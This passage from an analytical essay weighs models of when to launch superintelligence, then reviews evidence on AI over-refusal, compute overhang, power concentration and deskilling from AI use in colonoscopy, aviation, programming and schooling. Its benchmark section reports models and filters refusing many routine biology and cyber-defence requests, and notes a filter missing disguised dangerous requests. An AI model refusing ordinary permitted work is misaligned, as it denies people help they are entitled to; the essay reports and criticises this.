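Waiting makes sense as long as another year removes more danger than people face by living through it. In Bostrom's model, that stops being true when the remaining risk falls to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r measures how fast the risk is falling. If the risk halves every year, r is 0.69 and p* is about 3.4 per cent. The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula and affects only how long the risk takes to fall to p*. With yearly halving, it falls from 99 per cent to 20 per cent in little more than two years. If safety research achieves nothing, waiting is pointless, and launching is the better choice in the model even at a risk of 95 per cent, because a 5 per cent chance of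 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, more than the 40 years people already have.

Few people would take that bet. Bostrom also tries versions in which people value extra years less the more they already have, and most of the delays are still short.

He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the faster progress ends. He recommends hurrying towards AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several scenarios, he would speed up development to reach the period of fast safety research sooner. This is good advice only if somebody can stop at the right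 moment, and a race to AGI may leave nobody with enough of a lead to do so.

### Two years for five percentage points

Carlsmith reasons in a similar way but thinks Bostrom's death rate is much too high. Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent a year by dividing one by 40, which treats a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old as equally likely to die next year. Carlsmith divides the roughly 60 million deaths a year by eight billion people and gets 0.75 per cent. His figure is better for a delay of a few years because it reflects actual deaths. Over several decades it would be too low for the people alive now, who would all be getting older.

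He also estimates a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of existential catastrophe from some other cause, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He concludes that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both background risks.

Suppose two years of delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent. Someone alive today has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an immediate launch. If the launch comes two years later, she has to survive two ordinary years and then the launch:

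0.9925² × 0.85 = 83.7 per cent

In a population of eight billion, the wait would leave nearly 300 million more survivors, even after about 120 million people die during it. At Bostrom's death rate, the gain is less than one percentage point.

Suppose progress stalls after those two years and the risk stays at 15 per cent. Each further year of waiting then lowers her chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points, with no benefit. The table gives the chance of survival in each case, assuming that a successful launch removes the background risk.

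| Survival of | Yearly background risk | Launch now | Launch after 2 years | Launch after 5 years | Gain used up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 80% | 80.8% | 74.9% | 2.4 years |
| A person, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 80% | 83.7% | 81.9% | 8 years |
| Civilisation | 0.1% | 80% | 84.8% | 84.6% | 61 years |

If the research had stalled at the outset, with the risk still at 20 per cent, every year of waiting would have been a loss. A government that orders a pause therefore needs a way to tell whether the research is working. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. If the risk is 1 per cent and falling by a twentieth each year, another year of waiting reduces it by only 0.05 percentage points, which is less than the background risk to civilisation.

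### Counting people who don't exist yet

The acceptable delay is much longer in the bottom row of the table because that row includes future generations. Someone born in 2400 would lose very little if superintelligence arrived ten years late, but they would never be born if humanity died out first. Another catastrophe during the delay would threaten future generations in a way that ordinary deaths don't, but in any one year it is much less likely than a given person's death from ordinary causes.

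If research kept cutting the risk by the same proportion each year as in the example, about 13 per cent, Bostrom's formula would give a best delay of about 2 years at his death rate and 10 years at Carlsmith's. For the survival of civilisation, the best delay would be about 23 years.

Critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people alive today care whether humanity continues, so a calculation that ignores this misrepresents even their interests. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. He added that he would not endorse the narrow view all things considered, but that it might be "a component in a more plausible complex view". That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means the short delays should not be read as advice to governments, and Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support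 any particular policy. His model implies that older people should generally be more impatient, but Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

Even concern for future generations doesn't justify waiting for perfect safety. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching against other dangers to civilisation and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If those other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, Carlsmith's figure, and the launch risk shrinks by only 3 per cent of its current level each year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 3 per cent.

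The background risk to civilisation might also rise during a pause, perhaps to 1 per cent a year if existing AI made engineered pandemics easier. Long delays would then look as bad for civilisation as they do for individuals. This is Carlsmith's biggest doubt, though he still expects the first few years of extra safety research to be worth the delay. Better vaccines and medicines would reduce the harm from waiting, so a pause that lets the antibiotic team keep its narrow tools does less harm than one that bans them.

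### Legitimate users

Most of the recent evidence on lost usefulness concerns refusals, which result from access limits and from training models to decline requests, rather than from removing knowledge. This evidence still shows how hard it is to block harmful uses without blocking good ones.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and agent software on two sets of biology tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 that concealed a hazard. The systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. A filter that looks for alarming words would block one of the routine tasks, which was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom. It would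 allow a hazardous task that asked for help in producing an unnamed protein, because only the attached sequence file revealed that the protein was a toxin.

Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model started reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks and the model declined 4 per cent. Refusals disrupt agents more, because one refusal can end a long job. If each of ten steps has a 5 per cent chance of triggering a refusal that ends the job, the job fails about 40 per cent of the time.

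Biologists probably meet fewer refusals in an ordinary week than the benchmark recorded, since many of its routine tasks contained words like "pathogen". Half of the 16 researchers behind the benchmark work at two biotechnology companies, which may have an interest in looser filters. Wintermute and colleagues accept that a cautious developer could reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks.

Better filters could prevent much of this loss. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a specialised filter that blocked 1.0 per cent of 300 harmless requests about proteins, while a general-purpose one blocked 11.3 per cent. But the paper also reports that the specialised filter's detection rate fell to 92 per cent when people disguised dangerous requests as legitimate research. The screening system in *BioFirewall* (2026) refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, but its developers generated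 those plans from fixed templates, and real scientists' wording varies much more.

Harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones in computer security, because defenders often have to do what attackers do. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall, but 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8 per cent of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused none of the requests about reading logs.

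Models refused 21.8 per cent of requests from students who said they had permission, against 11.6 per cent for other students. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. There is some reason to distrust such claims, since attackers make them too. A model can't verify a claim in a prompt, though a company can check a customer's identity before giving access.

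The models dated from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The unequal burden that Campbell and colleagues describe doesn't depend on the exact figures. An attacker can choose a model without safeguards, while a hospital's security team will probably use an approved one. Removing hacking knowledge from the approved model would hurt that team more than a refusal does, because no identity check could restore the knowledge. Removing it makes sense if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere, but much less sense once they can download it.

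Researchers know less about what is lost by letting AI advise but not act. Carlsmith guesses that tool AI will require bigger sacrifices than Aguirre hopes, but he doesn't measure them. A good test would give similar teams the same model, allow it to act for only half of them, and compare their mistakes as well as their speed. Time saved would overstate the benefit of letting AI act if people who do the work themselves catch more errors or keep skills they would otherwise lose.

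### Progress stored up behind a limit

A cap can stop developers from training stronger models while chips and methods keep improving. The first model trained after the cap ends could then be a very large jump from earlier ones. People call this unused progress an overhang. Suppose each year better methods triple what a given amount of computation can achieve, and the supply of chips doubles. Without a cap, developers could take a sixfold step every year. After a three-year cap, they could take all three steps at once, a 216-fold jump, without having studied any models in between. Bostrom also imagines a cap that lasts until ordinary computers can run dangerous models, when nobody could control them any more.

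The size of the overhang depends on what the limit covers. Companies buy chips and hire researchers because they expect to sell better models, so they would do both more slowly if they believed the limit would last. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also restricts research, which would make the overhang even smaller. Bostrom worries that people would miss the chance to get used to weaker systems before stronger ones arrive, but during a pause they could keep adapting to the AI they already had.

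Officials could also raise the cap in stages, which would fit with the safety standard Carlsmith prefers at each new level of capability. In the example, developers would then take the three sixfold steps one at a time, with safety tests after each. But if a limit collapses, perhaps because one country abandons a treaty, nobody controls the stages. A ten-year ban that is likely to break down could therefore be more dangerous than a two-year ban with a planned end.

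### Who holds the power?

Bostrom warns that a control system strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. If the rules exempted national security, they could also shift AI work from companies to the military, where the public sees less of it. Carlsmith shares much of this concern. He worries least about ordinary national regulators and much more about plans that merge all development into one project, or that rely on one country to enforce the limit with overwhelming, AI-powered military force.

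The people in charge might also never end the pause. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps waiting a little longer. If officials are usually neither very old nor very ill, each generation may have good personal reasons to leave the launch to the next. Competition would normally end the delay, but a single world authority would have no competitors.

Unrestrained development can concentrate power too. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* points out that a company that is a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, the first company to reach that point could soon be the equivalent of many years ahead. A limit on self-improvement could keep rivals closer together and would give legislatures time to restrict how governments and companies use AI. Legislatures might waste that time, though.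 Carlsmith also notes that power can become more concentrated during a pause, whereas technical knowledge about safety is unlikely to get worse. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to be transparent, and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date makes a permanent ban less likely, but it also releases the overhang if the limit ends all at once.

Some limits don't need a powerful enforcer. For example, a company can choose to use part of its lead over competitors to work on safety. Limits on who can use a model create a different imbalance of power. A company that reserves a model's full hacking abilities for itself and a few approved testers has a power the public lacks, and it decides who counts as a defender. Removing those abilities from every copy, including its own, would end that power, but defenders would also lose the model's help.

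## Do skilled people get worse at work they hand to AI?

Limiting AI means people get less help from it, but accepting that help can also have drawbacks. A doctor who lets software look for growths, or an accountant who lets it close the books, may get worse at doing that work alone. They might notice only when the software is unavailable or wrong.

### How a skill fades

The most familiar cause of deskilling is lack of practice. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) write that people need to keep doing mental work to avoid forgetting how to do it.

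Skilled people can become less attentive long before they forget what they know. A radiologist who expects software to mark the suspicious spots on a scan may look less carefully, even though she still knows what a tumour looks like. She may also be unable to discover that her judgement has got worse. When she reads a scan alone, she makes a judgement and can later learn whether it was right, but if the software has already marked the scan, she may never form a judgement of her own to check.

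These causes need different remedies. An inattentive radiologist might recover in a morning once she knew the software was off, but one who had forgotten what an early tumour looks like would need retraining. If people do worse just after they lose a machine's help, either could be the cause.

### Pilots and autopilots

Aviation has the longest record of skilled people handing work to machines. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants but also aircraft. Engineers automate what they can, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that hardly ever goes wrong. When it does, the operator has had little recent practice, and the situation probably demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated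 systems may need the most investment in training their operators.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which skills suffer when pilots rely on automation. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the controls, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to the automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

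Hand-flying can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann found in *Flying the needles* (2016) that airline pilots' fine control of an aircraft depended heavily on how much they had practised recently. Casner's study also had no earlier test of the same pilots for comparison. Even so, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider aviation the best-established template for what automation does to skill. That template is not reassuring for AI, because AI mostly takes over thinking, which gave Casner's pilots the most trouble.

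A little evidence also comes from offices. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### The Polish colonoscopies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

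Late in 2021, four Polish clinics began using AI software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked back at 1,443 examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

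Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large, but its exact size is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using similar software. Inattention is a more plausible explanation than forgetting, since doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like.

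But anything else that changed when the doctors started using AI could also be the cause. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which gave the clinics more room for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 non-screening examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

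The detection rate depends partly on which patients are examined. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 per cent of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from 60 to 50 per cent, the detection rate would drop by about 2 percentage points even if the doctors worked exactly as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in the detection rate. They could not adjust for anything missing from the records, and for 37 per cent of patients the records didn't give the reason for the examination.

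Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be closer to average when measured again. The clinic that started with the highest rate, 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 percentage points. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the 14 men from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. The five women, who had started well above average, therefore accounted for about two thirds of the fall. The best doctors may have had the most skill to lose, or their rates may have been high by chance in the first three months.

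The detection rate on days with AI is just as hard to interpret. It was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, or relying on the software may have harmed the doctors' searching more than the software helped it. If the second explanation is right, many trials of such software may exaggerate its benefits, because they compare it with the unaided work of doctors it has already made worse.

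In a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. A doctor might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on bringing hidden parts of the bowel into view or deciding which growths matter. They think this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. The study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply to these and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

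### Looking for the same effect elsewhere

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. At least two other studies have looked for the effect in colonoscopy without finding it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Three of them got worse and three got better. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but they had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss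 of skill.

This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. The statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software has gone, as would be expected if inattention caused it.

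However, a Japanese study didn't find the effect even while doctors were still using AI. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years, using AI in some examinations but not others. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The study doesn't rule out some harm from the software, since doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, but it does count against a large and general loss of skill.

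Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect. The colonoscopy evidence so far justifies checking how doctors perform without AI, but not assuming that they have got worse.

### Ten minutes with an assistant

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of the Polish study because chance decides who uses AI, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials with a total of 1,222 people recruited online in the United States.

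In the first trial, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three problems without it. The control group did all 15 without help. Anyone could skip a problem, and wrong answers didn't reduce their pay, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

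In the second trial, everyone worked on three easy problems without help, then 11 problems on which one group had AI, then three more without help. The third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. It had one opening question, five on which one group had AI, and three that everyone answered without help. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes. The table gives the results for the final three problems.

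| Trial | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. In all, they excluded 25 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, which left more people who were bad at fractions in the AI group. In the second trial they used the opening problems to decide whom to exclude, and the gap in solving shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The second trial was the largest and most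 careful of the fraction trials, so its result is the better guide.

How people used the assistant may matter too. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who ignored it solved 89 per cent, much more than the control group, which also worked without AI. This suggests that the people who ignored it were unusually able or keen. Those who asked for answers may have been less keen from the start, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the opening problems.

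None of the trials shows a lasting loss of skill. Adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just practised on about a dozen problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, so they may have been better warmed up. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last problems may have felt harder to people who had become used to instant answers, and that people who don't work through difficulties alone never learn what they are capable of, and so give up sooner.

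These effects could disappear by the next morning or build up over years of daily use, as Liu and colleagues fear, but nobody tested the participants again. A better trial would randomly assign skilled workers to use AI or work without it for several months, and test them without it before and after. It would then let them practise for a few weeks and test them once more. If the gap closed within a day, the cause was probably attention or effort. If closing it took weeks of practice, people had lost some skill.

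### Brain scans, correlations and surveys

Some better-known studies provide weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or without help. Activity in different parts of the brain was less connected the more help people had. In the first session, 83 per cent of those who used the language model couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai and colleagues note that the study had not been peer-reviewed. Other researchers have since published a critique of its analysis and reporting. Less connected activity during an easier task also doesn't show that someone has become less able to do a harder one.

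Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, studied 666 people and found that those who used AI more tended to do worse on measures of critical thinking, especially if they were young. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Gerlich told the news site PsyPost that cognitive offloading explained the link. But the correlation can't show which came first, because people who find critical thinking difficult have more reason to ask AI to do it for them.

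*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys over six months at one German campus, with only 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share of respondents using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent, but the surveys had no comparison group and didn't test whether anyone had become worse at working without AI. On the hardest problems, people's confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. If that is common, many people who rely on AI won't notice when they need to check it.

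### Skills and basic abilities

Cash and colleagues expect people to lose skills they hand over completely, but they are less worried about basic abilities. By a skill they mean something learned for a particular kind of task, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft. Basic abilities, such as working memory and focusing on one thing while ignoring others, support many skills. On this view, an accountant who lets AI do her books for ten years may forget how to do them, but she could still concentrate well enough to learn again.

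Cash and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from attempts to train basic abilities such as memory. People who practise a memory exercise get better at that exercise, but rarely at much else. The researchers argue that if basic abilities are so hard to improve, they may be equally hard to damage.

That is reasonable but not certain, because everyday life already exercises attention and memory a great deal. An hour of extra training might add little even if losing most of that everyday exercise would do harm. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly, and that nobody knows what decades of offloading would do, particularly if it began in early childhood. They also think the damage to skills depends on how people use AI, since asking for feedback leaves the person more of the work than asking for a finished answer.

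Earlier technologies give some grounds for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of more than 400,000 older adults in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be partly because people whose minds are failing stop using computers. Calculators left people to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can do much of the reasoning too.

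### A weaker person with a better machine

Losing a skill may still be worthwhile if the person and the machine do better together than the person did alone. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a mind includes the tools it thinks with. On that view, testing someone without AI is a little like testing an accountant without paper.

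Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the machine helps and how often it is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate in colonoscopy by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a doctor gains those 8.1 points when the software is on and, through deskilling, loses 6 points when it is off. If a is the share of her examinations in which it is on, she finds adenomas more often overall when

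8.1a > 6(1 − a), so a > 43 per cent

But if the trials compared AI with doctors whose unaided work had already become 6 points worse from using it, her real gain with the software on is only 2.1 points over her performance before AI. She then has to use it in more than 74 per cent of her examinations to find more overall than she did before. In the Polish clinics, doctors with AI found less than they used to find without it. If deskilling explains that whole difference, she would be better off never having started using AI.

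A person working with AI can also do worse than the AI would alone. Margondai and colleagues report that in experiments, people working with AI often performed worse than the better of the two would have alone, though most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's language models. The most common problem was that people accepted the AI's answers without checking them. A doctor improves on good software mainly by noticing the growths it misses, so she has to keep looking for growths herself.

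## Do beginners still learn when AI does the work?

A doctor who has come to rely on software can see from her records whether she finds fewer growths without it than she did five years ago. A trainee who has used the software since her first week has no earlier results to compare, so she can't tell that she never developed the skill. She also has little judgement of her own to check the software against.

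This makes never-skilling harder to spot than deskilling, and beginners are poor judges of their own ability even without AI. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 157 first-year medical students who practised on simulated patients, in which 95 to 98 per cent overestimated how well they had done. Beginners can also learn something false from AI, which the paper calls "mis-skilling". In an experiment it cites, medical students who read misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than they would have with no explanation, and their confidence no longer depended on whether they were right.

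Nobody has yet measured never-skilling among trainee doctors. The *Nature Medicine* article that warned of it in May 2026 acknowledged that there is no direct evidence from medical training, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. The best evidence comes from programming and school mathematics.

### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. All the programmers were told to work as fast as possible on two tasks, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

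The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The assistant did help people finish the second task. Everyone who had it finished, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The group without AI therefore learned more, even though some of its members got through less of the material.

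The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Debugging is also the skill that someone checking AI-written code needs most.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
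|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

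The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33 per cent. Those who asked only about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with, as in Liu and colleagues' trials.

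The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much people would remember a month later. The participants were new only to Trio, and more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Someone just learning to program would have less experience to draw on. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which don't require the user to think of questions.

### Hints instead of answers

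*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports a more direct test of whether a deliberately limited assistant protects learning. The experiment involved nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books, notes or computers. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

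The groups differed only in the help they had while practising. The control group used textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had GPT Tutor instead.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% above control | 17% below control |
| GPT Tutor | 127% above control | About the same as control |

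The two assistants in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) used the same model, GPT-4, and the same chat window. Unlike the other, GPT Tutor had hidden instructions, written with teachers' help, to give step-by-step hints rather than answers. It also had the correct solution to each problem.

That second difference makes the result harder to interpret, because GPT Base gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time and students often copied its mistakes. They may have done badly in the exam because they hadn't practised, because they had practised wrong methods, or both. The experiment shows that GPT Tutor's two changes together prevented the harm, but not whether withholding answers alone would have been enough. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so students would copy fewer wrong methods, but they would also have less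 reason to check an answer before copying it.

GPT Tutor was at least as capable as GPT Base, but it was restricted in how it behaved. It could have given students the answers, and access to them made its hints better. The experiment therefore doesn't support teaching students with weaker AI. The review *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* doesn't support it either. It combined the results of many studies and found no significant difference in learning between more and less capable versions of ChatGPT.

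The students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without the tutor, but they had only matched the control group, despite much higher practice scores.

A more recent trial shows that practice scores can overstate how much students have learned. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 153 students were learning to write mathematical proofs, and about half, chosen at random, got access to AI earlier than the rest. During that period, they scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others, after allowing for earlier homework. In the exam that followed, which both groups took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

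### When AI tutoring works

AI can also teach very well. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, compared an AI tutor with a physics class in which students work on problems together and get feedback from the lecturer. This is a demanding comparison, because students generally learn more in such classes than in ordinary lectures. The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reported that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

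According to the American broadcaster KQED, Kestin built the tutor to teach as he did. Students worked through the same activities as in his class, and the tutor had the feedback notes he planned to use there. It encouraged them to attempt each problem before it revealed the answer. So the trial compared one carefully planned lesson with another. It doesn't show what happens when a student uses an ordinary chatbot for homework, and it covered only two topics.

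In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, the US graduate school admission test, gained as much from an hour with an AI tutor as from an hour with a human one. Each tutor knew which questions the student had got wrong beforehand but never saw the final test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved on most measures by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above roughly five sixths of the others.

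The learners in these trials did the work that the test would later require, while the AI chose exercises, explained mistakes or gave feedback. Students using GPT Base could get an answer without doing that work, and most just asked for it.

But people can learn from an assistant that doesn't withhold anything. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, including ordinary ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without it. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest (0.28 standard deviations), and 3.9 points higher on another test a week later (0.21 standard deviations).

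One reason an unrestricted assistant helped these students but harmed the ones in Turkey may be that most of the undergraduates didn't use it to avoid the work. Of those who used AI, 61 per cent used it only for help, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9 per cent used it only to do the work for them. The essays from that 9 per cent were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write alone. The group was about seven people, so this result is only suggestive.

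The time limit probably mattered too. Students with and without AI spent about equally long on the task, and those with AI spent more of that time reading and searching. At home, a student can use AI to finish early and do something else. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform after ChatGPT's release, and found that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. That study did not randomly assign students, but its findings are consistent with research on Chinese secondary school students that Contractor and Reyes cite. In that research, the harm to exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. Those who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored just as well in the exam.

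Contractor and Reyes's result therefore shows that ordinary AI can make an hour of study more productive, but not that students who have AI will still study for the full hour.

### Study modes

Several companies now offer settings that guide users towards an answer instead of giving it right away. OpenAI has a Study Mode for ChatGPT, and Anthropic has learning modes for Claude Code, its programming assistant.

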